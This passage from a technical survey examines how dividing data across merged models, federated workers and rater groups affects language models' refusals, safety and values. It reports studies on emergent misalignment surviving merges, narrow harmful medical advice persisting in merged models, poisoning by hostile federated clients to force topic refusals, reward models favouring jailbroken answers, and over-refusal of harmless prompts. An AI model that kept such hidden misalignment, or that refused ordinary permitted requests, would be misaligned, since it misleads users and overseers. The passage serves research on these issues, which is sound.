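|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% safety mix | −56.6% | 67.4% | −54.7% | 71.0% |
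| Linear merge | −49.1% | 76.0% | −48.6% | 75.0% |
| SLERP | −58.2% | 72.6% | −57.8% | 78.0% |
| TIES | −45.2% | 74.9% | −65.1% | 63.6% |
| DARE-TIES | −56.1% | 70.0% | −55.9% | 78.5% |

Aakanksha and colleagues conclude that merging works better than mixing. The evidence is fairly consistent for general performance, where seven of the eight merges beat the mix. It is weaker for safety, since three of the four merges after SFT were more harmful than the mix, although DARE-TIES was only half a point worse. TIES improved safety the most after DPO but had the worst safety result after SFT.

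Only SLERP beat the mix on both measures at both stages, and its advantage in safety after SFT was just 1.6 points. That advantage looks even less secure when broken down by language, because the SLERP model was more harmful than the mix in English, Spanish, Arabic and Russian, and a gain of at least 12 points in Hindi pulled up the average. The researchers also tried several merging weights for each method but used a single mix as the baseline, so the merges had more chances to do well.

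SLERP's nine-point lead over the linear merge more likely comes from the merging weights, which Aakanksha and colleagues let vary from layer to layer in every method except the linear merge. SLERP's arc probably doesn't explain the lead, because it is so close to a plain average when the models share a starting point.

Their other experiment is more informative about how to split data. They trained six models, one per language, with safety data making up 15 per cent of each model's training data. Merging these with TIES reduced harm by up to 6.6 points more than training one model on all six languages, and raised the general win rate by 3.8 points. When only one of the merged models had trained on safety data, the same method at the same stage of training had produced a model 11.4 points more harmful than the one trained on the mix. The two experiments differ in other ways, including the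 number of models, but the contrast suggests that which models train on the safety data matters more than the merging rule. Merging only the English, French and Spanish models worked even better, by about 2 points in safety and 6 in general performance.

#### Helpful, honest and harmless models

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in a paper also titled *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, made a broader comparison. They sorted ten preference datasets into five groups by whether the data concerned helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness or a pair of these. They trained one model on each group with DPO, then compared 13 ways of merging the five models with three ways of mixing the data. Their overall score is the average relative improvement in helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

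With Llama 3 8B, the best mixture improved the score by 10.2 per cent. Plain averaging improved it by 7.4 per cent, less than one of the five models did alone (9.7 per cent). The researchers' own method, RESM, improved it most, by 15.0 per cent. RESM breaks each task vector into its main directions and adjusts them so that the models interfere less with one another. Only four of the 13 merging methods clearly beat the best mixture.

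Most of RESM's advantage comes from the harmlessness score, which is the average of two different tests:

| Llama 3 8B | Safe answers to harmful prompts | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 91.2 | 27.0 |
| Best mixture | 92.1 | 50.1 |
| Plain average | 91.7 | 41.5 |
| RESM | 89.9 | 69.3 |

RESM made the model much less likely to refuse harmless prompts but slightly less safe on harmful ones. That may be worthwhile for a model that originally refused almost three-quarters of these harmless prompts, but it doesn't show that merging preserves caution better than mixing does. Mistral 7B originally refused far less, and RESM improved its scores on both tests. The overall gain was only 3.4 per cent, compared with 1.5 per cent for the best mixture and almost nothing for plain averaging.

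#### How long the experts train

The equations above suggest that longer runs should be harder to merge. Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, tested this with experts for mathematics, code, instruction following, multilingual tasks and safety. They trained each expert for up to five times as long as it took to reach its lowest loss on held-out data, then merged all five. For safety, they measured how often the merged model refused harmful requests from HarmBench. These are the results for a Qwen 3.5 model with 4 billion parameters:

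| Merging method | Refusals when experts stop at lowest loss | Highest refusal rate | Refusals at five times that length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple averaging | 25.5% | 25.5% | 6.0% |
| Task arithmetic | 42.0% | 50.0% | 44.0% |
| TIES | 53.5% | 68.5% | 64.0% |
| DARE-TIES | 53.5% | 61.5% | 61.5% |

Simple averaging gives each expert a weight of one-fifth, so it cuts the safety expert's changes by 80 per cent. Task arithmetic uses the same task vectors but allows a larger scale, and at its best it doubled the highest refusal rate achieved by averaging. Much of averaging's poor result may therefore come from shrinking the changes rather than from conflict between the experts. Kozodoi and colleagues suggest that refusal depends on a fairly localised set of changes. If few other experts alter those weights, TIES would keep the changes close to full size.

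One recommendation is to train experts for longer than usual before merging them with TIES or DARE-TIES. Whether this improves safety depends on the model. At 2 billion parameters, refusals under TIES peaked at 36.0 per cent when the experts stopped at their lowest loss and fell to 16.5 per cent when they trained three times as long. The tests covered only harmful requests, so some of the extra refusals could come from a model that refuses more requests of every kind.

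A fifth method, greedy soup, adds experts one at a time and keeps each only if it improves the merged model's score on held-out tasks. At 4 billion parameters, the merged models' refusal rate never exceeded 23 per cent. Kozodoi and colleagues point out that the selection used accuracy scores, so it may have left out the safety expert whenever that expert lowered accuracy. Any developer who tunes merging weights only on capability benchmarks runs the same risk.

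### When one parent is misaligned, or both are

In *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, Zhou and Rodolà (2026) studied how merging affects behaviour that nobody trained directly, unlike safety behaviour, which developers train deliberately. One of their examples is emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow training on narrow bad advice. They used released versions of Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B that had been trained on either bad medical advice or risky financial advice. Each version is a small LoRA adapter added to the original model.

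They first merged the medical and financial adapters, which had learned different narrow habits but the same broad misalignment. They then merged a misaligned adapter with a benign one from an unrelated task, scaled to the same size. The table shows how much of the broad misalignment remained. For two misaligned parents, 100 per cent would mean a rate equal to the weighted average of the parents' rates.

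| Weight of the second adapter | Qwen, both misaligned | Qwen, second benign | Llama, both misaligned | Llama, second benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89% | 78% | 92% | 77% |
| 0.2 | 91% | 62% | 86% | 45% |
| 0.3 | 83% | 37% | 88% | 19% |
| 0.4 | 96% | 10% | 83% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 1% | 92% | 1% |

When both adapters were misaligned, the merged model kept 83 to 96 per cent of the misalignment at every weight tested. When one was benign and the two were weighted equally, about 1 per cent remained, even though the merged model still included half of the misaligned adapter's original change. Mixing in a random adapter, or scaling the misaligned one down, had similar effects, so the reduction did not require a second adapter trained to behave well.

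If a developer splits bad examples at random among ten runs, every model may learn the same slight tendency, and averaging the models would probably preserve it. If all the bad examples go to one run, averaging that model with the nine clean ones would probably remove most of the visible misalignment. That is an extrapolation from merges of two adapters, and discarding the model trained on the bad examples would still be safer.

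#### The narrow harm lasts longer

The misaligned models also kept giving bad advice on the subject they had trained on, and this narrow harm faded more slowly than the broad misalignment. When the Qwen medical model had a weight of 0.6 and its benign partner 0.4, 37 per cent of the harmful medical behaviour remained, compared with 10 per cent of the broad misalignment. Zhou and Rodolà compared the two rates at seven weights for each of four misaligned models. Significantly more of the narrow harm remained in 22 of the 28 comparisons, and the order was not reversed in any of them. The pattern was the same on Llama with two other benign partners.

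A merged model can therefore pass general tests for misalignment and still give dangerous medical advice. Both behaviours had almost disappeared when the runs were weighted equally, so the risk is greatest when the misaligned run has more than half of the weight. The risk also depends on what the misaligned run is merged with. One strongly aligned adapter, merged without rescaling, removed both kinds of harm at a weight of only 0.1.

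To find out why the broad behaviour fades first, Zhou and Rodolà deleted parts of the misaligned adapters without merging them. In the Qwen medical adapter, keeping the largest quarter of the changes preserved 74 per cent of the broad misalignment and 86 per cent of the narrow harm, while keeping a random quarter preserved neither. The narrow behaviour survived random deletion better than the broad behaviour in all 30 comparisons across the models, which suggests that the adapters store it more redundantly.

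Good behaviour might fade in the same order. If the broad improvement that Kutasov and colleagues got from advice about users' dilemmas is also less redundant than the trained behaviour, a merged model could still give good advice about dilemmas but lose some of the improvement elsewhere. None of these studies tested this.

The results also complicate the case for TIES. In Zhou and Rodolà's merges with a benign partner, linear merging and DARE preserved the most of both behaviours, while TIES and DARE-TIES preserved the least. At a benign weight of 0.1, the Qwen model kept 85 per cent of its broad misalignment under linear merging and 48 per cent under TIES. Kozodoi and colleagues found the opposite order for refusals. A likely reason is that they merged five models, so simple averaging shrank every task vector to a fifth of its size, whereas a linear merge of two models at 0.9 and 0.1 shrinks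 the first model's vector by only a tenth. The number of models and their weights probably matter as much as the merging rule.

#### An ability that only joint training produced

The other test used activation oracles, models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activations. One oracle was trained to classify activations, a second to answer questions about system prompts, and a third to do both. Zhou and Rodolà asked each to identify a secret word that another model had been trained to hide, a task none of the oracles had been trained on.

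The oracle trained on both datasets succeeded 23.7 per cent of the time on Qwen3-8B. Neither of the other two oracles exceeded 9.5 per cent, and the merged oracles scored between 6.2 and 12.6 per cent. The best merge kept 84 per cent of the jointly trained oracle's trained skill at classification but only 53 per cent of its ability to find secret words.

Better merging weights would not have closed the gap. Zhou and Rodolà looked for the combination of the two single-task changes that came closest to the joint oracle's change:

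$$\min_{\alpha,\beta}\ \lVert \Delta_{\text{joint}} - \alpha\,\Delta_1 - \beta\,\Delta_2 \rVert^2.$$

The best combination accounted for only 37 per cent of the joint change, measured by squared size, and using separate values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each part of the network raised this to 40 per cent. The rest lay in directions that neither single-task run had taken. This remainder scored zero by itself, but adding it back in increasing amounts raised the score almost linearly to 23.7 per cent.

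So a model trained on two datasets in one run can learn something that it would not learn from either alone and that merging separately trained models cannot recover. The joint run presumably also used more data in total, which may explain part of its advantage. Finding secret words is an ability, and nobody has shown that a value can depend as much on joint training. Nadaf's comparison of one run on four domains with four merged runs gave only a weak hint that one can.

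All of these merges combined small adapters, so merges of full models could behave differently. A language model labelled which answers were misaligned, and its labels agreed well with those of a second model and one human annotator.

### Training the runs so that they merge well

Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models*, changed the data in each run instead of the merging rule. They first merged pure experts in code and mathematics, using Qwen3-4B. Increasing the code expert's weight lowered the score on a mathematics test from about 85 per cent to below 50, and no merge matched both experts.

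They then gave each run some of the other's data, training one on 70 per cent mathematics and 30 per cent code and the other on the reverse. Merges of these two runs did well on both subjects across a wide range of merging weights.

Part of this is to be expected. If the first run has weight $\alpha$, the merged model's effective share of mathematics is roughly

$$0.7\alpha + 0.3(1-\alpha) = 0.3 + 0.4\alpha,$$

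which never goes below 30 per cent or above 70. Changing the weights therefore changes less. But this cannot explain why the mixed runs also merged better near equal weights, where both kinds of merge have an effective share of one-half.

The example with two quadratic losses shows another reason. A run with 70 per cent of its data from the first dataset ends at about 0.81, and a run with 30 per cent ends at about 0.26. Their average is 0.53, close to the 0.6 from joint training, while the average of two runs trained on one dataset each is 0. Each mixed run has already balanced the two datasets to some extent, so averaging causes less error.

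Kim and colleagues also tested answer length, which is closer to a disposition. They trained one model to answer briefly and another to reason at length, and wanted a merged model that would do either on request. When each model had trained on only one style, the merged model gave either long answers or short answers to everything, depending on which model had more weight in the merge. When each had trained on a 70/30 mixture of the two styles, the merged model used the style requested. Mixed examples may teach a model *when* to use each style, which examples of only one style don't require it to learn. The same might apply to refusing harmful requests while answering harmless ones, but the study measured only capabilities and the length of answers.

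The full method alternates training with merging. The first round uses pure experts. The researchers test many merges, make the best one the new starting model, and use the scores to choose a data mixture for each run in the next round. Repeated merging stops the runs from drifting far apart. The method had the highest average score on both models tested, using about 70 to 75 per cent of the original experts' training budget.

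Cohere's released model Command A was built with two rounds of merging, each combining six experts. The first merge was riskier for safety because the safety data went mainly into one run. Averaging the six experts with equal weights would have shrunk the safety expert's changes to a sixth of their size.

In the second merge, by contrast, all six of the later experts started from a model that already included some of the first safety expert's changes. The linear merge scales only the changes that the runs make after $\theta_0$, so behaviour already present in the starting model stays at full strength unless the runs weaken it. A developer who wants to preserve a value through merging can therefore train it into the model before the runs split, or put some of the relevant data in every run, as Aakanksha and colleagues did with their six languages.

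Safety training can also be done after merging. When Aakanksha and colleagues merged their models after SFT and then applied DPO to the merged model, harmful answers fell by 61.2 per cent, compared with 57.8 per cent when they applied DPO to each model before merging. The general win rate was lower, at 74 per cent instead of 78 per cent.

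## Workers with unequal shards that synchronise during training

Cohere merged its experts twice while building Command A. Other developers average their runs' weights hundreds of times during training, and each run continues from the latest average. Researchers usually call these runs workers or clients. Each worker usually keeps its own shard throughout and shares only its weights with the others.

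### Federated averaging

The basic method, federated averaging (FedAvg), was designed for mobile phones whose data has to stay on the device. In each round, a server sends the current weights $\theta^{(t)}$ to the workers. Worker $k$ takes $H$ training steps on its own $n_k$ examples and sends back its new weights, $\theta_k^{(t)}$. The server then averages them:

$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \sum_k w_k\,\theta_k^{(t)}, \qquad w_k = \frac{n_k}{\sum_j n_j}.$$

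*Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) notes that training with periodic synchronisation is ordinary data-parallel training when every worker takes one step per round with the same batch size. With only one round, it is the linear merge from the previous section.

During its $H$ steps, each worker moves towards the best weights for its own shard, which may not be the best for all the data, an effect called client drift.

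### How the interval changes the result

The previous section's example with two quadratic losses shows the effect of drift. The first worker's best weight is +1 and the second's is −1, and the first loss has four times the curvature. With a step size of 0.1, each local step covers 40 per cent of the first worker's remaining distance and 10 per cent of the second's. Starting from $\theta$, the workers therefore end a round at

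$$1 + 0.6^H(\theta - 1) \qquad \text{and} \qquad -1 + 0.9^H(\theta + 1).$$

Training settles where the average of these two weights equals $\theta$:

$$\theta^* = \frac{0.9^H - 0.6^H}{2 - 0.9^H - 0.6^H}.$$

| Local steps between averagings | Final weight |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.21 |
| 20 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 0.00 |

Joint training gives a weight of 0.6, while merging the finished runs once gives a weight of 0. Lengthening the interval between synchronisations moves the weight from 0.6 towards 0, even though the data and its division stay the same. If a positive weight made the model refuse, a developer could remove most of its tendency to refuse simply by synchronising less often.

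Patel, Glasgow and colleagues (2024), in *The Limits and Potentials of Local SGD for Distributed Heterogeneous Learning*, derive the general formula for quadratic losses. With one weight and equally weighted workers, it is

$$\theta^* = \frac{\sum_k C_k\,\theta_k^*}{\sum_k C_k}, \qquad C_k = 1 - (1 - \eta a_k)^H,$$

where $\theta_k^*$ is worker $k$'s best weight, $a_k$ is its curvature and $\eta$ is the step size. $C_k$ is the fraction of the distance to its own best weight that a worker covers in one round. After one step, these fractions are proportional to curvature, which gives the joint optimum. After very many steps they all equal 1, which gives a plain average.

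If all the workers have the same curvature, the synchronisation interval doesn't matter, because averaging cancels the drift between them. A smaller step size also reduces the bias. With $\eta = 0.01$ and ten local steps, the example settles at 0.56 instead of 0.21. The usual learning rate decay late in a run might therefore undo some of the bias, if enough rounds remain for the weights to move back.

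Unequal step counts can do more damage. If the first worker takes one step per round and the second takes ten, the weight settles at −0.24, on the other side of zero. *Tackling the Objective Inconsistency Problem in Heterogeneous Federated Optimization* (2020) shows that FedAvg then minimises a different objective from the intended one and can end up arbitrarily far from the joint optimum.

### DiLoCo's inner and outer steps

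DiLoCo adapts this method to language models. It is in demand partly because supplying enough power to one site is difficult. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports that some companies already train across several data centres and that startups have trained models of about 10 billion parameters on machines on different continents. One of these models, INTELLECT-1, synchronised only once every 38 minutes.

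In the original version, which Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) describe in *DiLoCo*, each worker takes about 500 "inner" steps with AdamW, a version of Adam. The system then averages the workers' changes into an "outer gradient",

$$\Delta^{(t)} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\theta^{(t-1)} - \theta_k^{(t)}\right),$$

and uses it to take one "outer" step. This step has momentum, so it also continues partly in the direction of earlier ones. Douillard and colleagues found that momentum worked much better than plain averaging of the weights. They also tried combining the changes with a sign-based rule from TIES, which did slightly worse than averaging them.

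Momentum probably does not remove the bias that drift causes. In Patel and colleagues' formula, the size of the outer step does not affect where training settles, because training stops only when the workers' changes cancel, and momentum does not alter that condition. But the formula assumes plain gradient descent on quadratic losses, so it is only a rough guide to DiLoCo.

Douillard and colleagues compared random shards with shards that differed in content. They used a 150-million-parameter model and C4, a corpus of web text. To make the unequal shards, they grouped documents by a pretrained model's internal representation of them. The model first trained normally for 24,000 steps, and each worker then took 64,000 more. The table shows the final perplexity and how much the clustered shards changed it:

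| Workers | Random shards | Clustered shards | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.23 | 15.18 | −0.05 |
| 8 | 15.08 | 15.02 | −0.06 |
| 16 | 15.02 | 14.91 | −0.11 |
| 64 | 14.95 | 14.96 | +0.01 |

Training progressed faster at first on random shards than on unequal ones, but the final results were almost the same. Data-parallel training on the same amount of data reached a perplexity of 15.30, and DiLoCo with eight workers did slightly better. Synchronising every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9 per cent.

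Unequal shards may have done so little harm because the workers' drifts mostly cancelled. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Federated Averaging with Heterogeneous Data* (2022) proposes testing this by starting every worker at the joint optimum, running one round and measuring how far the average moves. On several real datasets, the average hardly moved. In the example with two quadratics, a round of ten steps would move it from 0.6 to 0.28, so drifts may cancel more on real shards than in the example. But Douillard and colleagues' clusters all came from one web corpus, and shards from different languages or institutions could differ more.

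### One language per worker

In *HeLoCo*, Al Asif, Diem and colleagues (2026) tested a more extreme split. They trained a 15-million-parameter model with five workers, each of which had text in only one language: English, German, Spanish, French or Italian. The workers ran at different speeds and did not wait for one another, so a slow worker's update was out of date when it arrived because others had already changed the shared model.

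HeLoCo corrects each arriving update by comparing its parts with the direction in which the shared model has recently moved. It keeps the parts that align with that direction, turns weakly related parts towards it and shrinks parts that point against it.

In one set of runs, each worker trained on a single language. The English worker supplied 58 per cent of all updates, and the two slowest workers together supplied 12 per cent. HeLoCo's final loss was 7.91, compared with 7.96 for the best earlier method. With i.i.d. shards and the same worker speeds, HeLoCo's loss was 7.35 and the earlier method's was 7.41. The choice of method therefore affected the loss much less than how the data was divided. One likely reason is that, when each worker has one language, the model learns most from the fastest worker's language.

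A second set of runs compared HeLoCo with ordinary DiLoCo, in which everyone waits for the slowest worker:

| Seconds per step, by worker | HeLoCo's loss | DiLoCo's loss | HeLoCo's advantage in equal time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 6.50 | 6.62 | 1.8% |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 15 | 6.66 | 6.62 | 22.1% |
| 1, 1, 1, 15, 15 | 6.84 | 6.62 | 18.9% |
| 1, 15, 15, 15, 15 | 7.64 | 6.62 | −0.3% |

The two loss columns compare the methods after the same amount of training text. HeLoCo's largest gain, 22.1 per cent, comes from not having to wait. With equal text, DiLoCo did slightly better in the case where HeLoCo gained most, and much better when four of the five workers were slow.

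When one worker was slow, the model got worse at that worker's language. When most of the workers were very slow, the model instead began to forget the fast worker's language late in training. The average loss barely reflected this, because gains in the other languages offset it. Letting each worker take whichever shard had been used least so far made performance much more even across languages.

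If one worker held most of the safety examples, that worker's speed could affect the final model's refusals in the same way. Al Asif and colleagues did not test this, but it would be a reason not to tie such a shard to one machine.

### Correcting for drift

The simplest corrections are to synchronise more often, which needs more communication, or to lower the learning rate, which slows training. Several other methods try to avoid these drawbacks, and each depends on an assumption about the workers.

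FedProx adds a penalty, $\frac{\mu}{2}\lVert\theta - \theta^{(t)}\rVert^2$, for moving away from the weights the worker received. It assumes that useful local learning does not require a large move. In the two-quadratic example, a penalty with $\mu = 4$ raises the result after very long rounds from 0 to 0.43, which is still short of 0.6. The penalty also slows progress in each round.

SCAFFOLD estimates how each worker's gradient differs from the average gradient and corrects every local step for the difference. At the joint optimum the average gradient is zero, so workers with accurate estimates stay there, and the example remains at 0.6 for any interval between synchronisations. The estimates have to be recent. Patel and colleagues describe a simpler version that measures the difference only once, at the start. It works perfectly if all the workers' losses have the same curvature, but in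 the example the curvatures differ, and after very long rounds this version would overshoot to 0.94. SCAFFOLD also assumes that workers take equal numbers of steps. In simulations in *Tackling the Objective Inconsistency Problem*, a related method sometimes diverged when the number of steps varied at random.

FedNova, the method that paper proposes, divides each worker's change to the model by the number of steps the worker took, so that a fast worker doesn't dominate just because it took more steps. When all workers take the same number of steps, FedNova is identical to FedAvg, so it doesn't correct drift that comes from the data alone.

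HeLoCo assumes that the shared model's recent direction is a good guide. That is reasonable when a worker's update is outdated, but an update may also differ from the others because the worker's shard contains something theirs do not. If four shards train the model to comply and the fifth trains it to refuse, HeLoCo could weaken the fifth worker's update because it differs from the rest.

A developer who controls the split can also make the shards more alike, though hospitals and banks that cannot share data don't have this option. *Optimizing Multilingual LLMs via Federated Learning* (2026) varied how many languages each client had, from one to a broad mixture. Clients with one language seemed to converge faster, in large part because they settled early on weights that suited only their own data. Clients with more mixed data could train usefully for longer and reached a better shared model.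 Kim and colleagues saw a similar benefit from mixing the data before a merge.

### Refusals and bias after repeated averaging

The DiLoCo and HeLoCo experiments measured only how well the models predicted text, so a finding of no degradation doesn't show that the models' values were unaffected. If refusal examples make up 1 per cent of the data and the loss on them rises by 0.5, the average loss rises by only 0.005, which is too little to notice in most comparisons.

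Loss can also be a poor guide to how a model will respond to later training. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* took a 550-million-parameter model through pretraining, midtraining and SFT. Pretraining with DiLoCo was stable, though its loss was about 0.15 to 0.20 higher than with data-parallel training. After SFT, the DiLoCo model scored 24.7 per cent on MMLU, a four-option knowledge test on which guessing scores 25, while the data-parallel model scored 33.0. Switching to data-parallel training after DiLoCo pretraining did not help. The training text was shuffled, so unequal shards were not the cause. The experiment measured only the capabilities of one small model, but safety training also happens after pretraining and might also work less well on a model pretrained with DiLoCo.

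*Responsible Federated LLMs via Safety Filtering and Constitutional AI* (Noh and Baek, 2025) is one of a few studies that have measured safety after federated fine-tuning. It divided 20,000 training examples evenly among 20 clients, and 30 per cent of the answers in each client's data were harmful. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave harmless responses to 99.6 per cent of the harmful requests in AdvBench before training, but only 72.5 per cent after training with FedAvg and 72.7 per cent with SCAFFOLD. The two methods probably did equally badly because every client had a similar mixture, which left little drift for SCAFFOLD to correct. The test works by matching set phrases, and the model's general conversation scores also fell sharply, so some of the drop may reflect worse writing rather than more help with harmful requests.

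In every round, Noh and Baek also ran a short stage of safety training on the server, in which the model revised its own answers to follow written principles and then trained on the revisions. This brought the FedAvg score back to 96.2 per cent. They did not train a model on the pooled data, so their results cannot show whether averaging reduced or increased the harm.

Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-FedLLM*, concentrated the harmful data in some of the clients instead. When a fifth of the clients had it, the shared model's safety score fell by about a third. This is consistent with Zhou and Rodolà's finding that an equal merge with a benign model removed nearly all broad misalignment, because repeated averaging dilutes a worker's influence less than a single merge does. Suppose one worker in five moves a weight from 0 to −1 and the other four workers' shards have no effect on it.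 One merge leaves the weight at −0.2. If every worker then restarts from the average and the same worker moves the weight to −1 again each round, the merged weight is −0.36 after two rounds and −0.89 after ten.

The same arithmetic applies to good data, so safety examples held by one worker could eventually have nearly their full effect, as long as the other shards don't contain data that counteracts them.

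*Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) found that a hostile minority of clients could also make the shared model refuse to discuss a chosen topic.

*Bias Propagation in Federated Learning* (2023) found that bias against demographic groups could spread from a few participants to all of them. Training on pooled data could make models fairer than training separately, but federated learning did not reliably keep that benefit, even when it improved accuracy. *Silent Failures in Federated Personalization of Foundation Models* (2026) warns that opposite biases may not cancel out, because conflicting updates can interfere and leave the shared model more biased than any one participant's.

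None of these studies measured refusals or opinions while keeping the shards fixed and varying only the synchronisation interval. Jiang, Liu and Sarkar (2026), in *Vision Paper*, note that no benchmark exists for alignment in distributed training. They propose dividing existing preference datasets by language, domain or demographic group, then reporting the result for the worst-served client as well as the average.

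## Preference data divided among groups of people

Preference data records which answers people prefer, so splitting it by client, country or demographic group can also separate people with different values. Developers can pool the groups' judgements, train a separate model on each group's judgements, or train on each group separately and then combine the results. This choice determines whose preferences the final model follows.

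### Two groups that disagree

Suppose 70 per cent of raters, group A, choose answer $x$ over answer $y$ nine times in ten. The other 30 per cent, group B, choose $y$ nine times in ten. If everyone judges the same number of pairs and the developer pools the labels, $x$ wins a share of

$$0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.66.$$

A reward model learns to score answers from people's comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, it would score $x$ above $y$ by $\ln(0.66/0.34)$, which is also about 0.66.

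In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer then trains the chatbot to give answers that score well. As in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ keeps the trained model $\pi$ close to the starting model $\pi_0$. At the optimum, the probability of an answer with reward $r$ is its starting probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a starting model that gives both answers equally often, the trained model gives $x$ about 760 times as often as $y$. It almost never gives group B's answer, even though the labels favoured $x$ by only about two to one. DPO has the same problem because it has the same optimum, even though it doesn't use a separate reward model.

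If the developer trains on each group's data separately, each reward gap is $\ln 9$, or about 2.2, in favor of that group's answer. Each model then gives its own group's answer about 3.5 billion times as often as the other answer.

A random split of the raters would usually give every shard a similar mix of the two groups, so every model would favour $x$. But in a shard with only ten raters drawn at random, group B outnumbers group A about 5 per cent of the time, and a model trained on such a shard would favour $y$. This chance depends on the number of raters, not the number of labels, because a thousand labels from ten people still reflect only ten people's preferences.

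A developer who has trained the groups separately can still combine the results, and the method matters a great deal:

| Method | How often the model gives $x$ for each $y$ |
|---|---|
| Pool the labels | 760 |
| Average the rewards, weighted by group size | 6,561 |
| Average the rewards, with equal weight for each group | 1 |
| Average the two models' probabilities, weighted by group size | 2.3 |

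Averaging rewards by group size favours the majority even more than pooling does. Pooling averages the groups' choices, which brings them closer to an even split, and then turns the result into a reward. Averaging the rewards combines the groups' strong preferences without first weakening them in this way.

Averaging rewards also gives more influence to people who choose consistently. Suppose group B, which makes up 30 per cent of the raters, chose $y$ 999 times in 1,000. The model could then favour $y$ if rewards were averaged by group size, even where it would favour $x$ if labels were pooled. But people who choose consistently don't necessarily care more, since they can be perfectly consistent about a trivial matter of style.

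### Which answer pooling favours

Pooling can have stranger results when there are more than two possible answers. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study what they call hidden context, which is anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. The rater's identity is usually hidden context because developers combine the labels anonymously.

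They prove that if developers compare every pair of answers equally often and collect enough data, a flexible reward model ranks answers by their Borda count. This is a voting rule that scores each answer by its average win rate. Up to a rescaling that does not affect the ranking, it is

$$\text{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|-1} \sum_{b \ne a} p(a,b),$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of answers and $p(a,b)$ is the share of comparisons in which raters prefer $a$ to $b$.

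Suppose 60 per cent of raters rank three answers $x, y, z$ from best to worst, and 40 per cent rank them $y, z, x$. Answer $x$ wins 60 per cent of its comparisons with each of the others, so its Borda count is 0.6. Answer $y$ wins 40 per cent of its comparisons with $x$ and all of its comparisons with $z$, so its Borda count is 0.7. The reward model therefore scores $y$ highest, although most raters put $x$ first. If the developer had left out $z$, which nobody put first, the model would have scored $x$ highest.

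Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this rule gives raters an incentive to misreport their preferences. For example, if the 60 per cent falsely claim to prefer $z$ to $y$, the count for $y$ falls to 0.4 and $x$ wins.

The Borda count also gives little weight to how much an answer matters to someone. In the paper's example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users come from high-income families. These users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. If the information is worth 10 points to the 20 per cent of users who need it and minus 1 point to everyone else, mentioning it has an average benefit of 1.2 points per user, but answers that mention it lose 80 per cent of comparisons.

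Collecting more comparisons would not solve this. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. The two rankings agree in some cases, such as when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer. Maximising the average may also not always be the right goal, since it could give a few people with extreme preferences a lot of influence.

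### Splitting helpful from harmless judgements

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested the effect of hidden context using HH-RLHF. They trained one reward model on the dataset's helpfulness half, one on its harmlessness half and one on both. They measured how often each model preferred a harmful response to a safe one for jailbreak prompts, and how often it agreed with human raters about which answer was more helpful.

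| Training data | Prefers the jailbroken response | Agrees with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful half | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmless half | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both halves | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The split produced reward models with very different values. The model trained on harmlessness data judged helpfulness no better than chance, while the one trained on helpfulness data often rewarded compliance with jailbreaks. A model trained on the pooled data fell between the two, but still scored the harmful response higher a quarter of the time. These results are for the reward models themselves, and a chatbot trained with them might behave somewhat differently.

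Their remedy, distributional preference learning, predicts a range of possible scores for each answer instead of one. A wide range suggests that raters judged by different standards. When the researchers ranked answers by a score near the bottom of the range, one version ranked the jailbroken response higher 13.4 per cent of the time, down from 32.1 per cent. Its agreement with raters on helpfulness stayed at 66.2 per cent. The method can detect disagreement without information about who the raters are, but it cannot identify a user's group.

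### The limits of one reward model

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, ask how badly a single reward model must serve a group whose preferences differ from everyone else's. They show that the distance between the pooled reward model's parameters, $\phi^*$, and the best parameters for group $u$, $\phi_u^*$, satisfies

$$\lVert \phi^* - \phi_u^* \rVert \ge \frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{4D}.$$

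Here $\eta_u$ is the group's share of the data, $\epsilon$ measures how much its preferences differ from the other groups', and $D$ is an upper limit on the size of the numbers that describe each answer. With only two groups, $\epsilon$ is the distance between their choice probabilities.

In the 70/30 example, $\epsilon$ is 0.8, and the numerator is 0.24 for group A and 0.56 for group B. The pooled reward misstates both groups' preferences, and the error is also larger for group B, the minority. The pooled reward gap of 0.66 is 1.5 below what group A's choices imply and 2.9 above what group B's imply.

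Chakraborty and colleagues extend this result to the trained chatbot and call it an impossibility theorem. It applies to a reward model that gives the same score for every user, so a model that receives information about the user can avoid the bound. The bound is also uninformative when there are several groups and $\epsilon$ is not positive.

Their alternative gives each group its own reward model and trains one chatbot to do as well as possible for the group it serves worst:

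$$\max_\pi\, \min_u\, \left( \mathbb{E}_\pi[r_u] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_0) \right).$$

If the two groups' rewards in the 70/30 example are centred on zero, this model gives each answer half the time. The centring is a choice, because comparisons measure only differences between rewards. Someone has to decide what counts as an equally good outcome for each group before judging which group is worse off.

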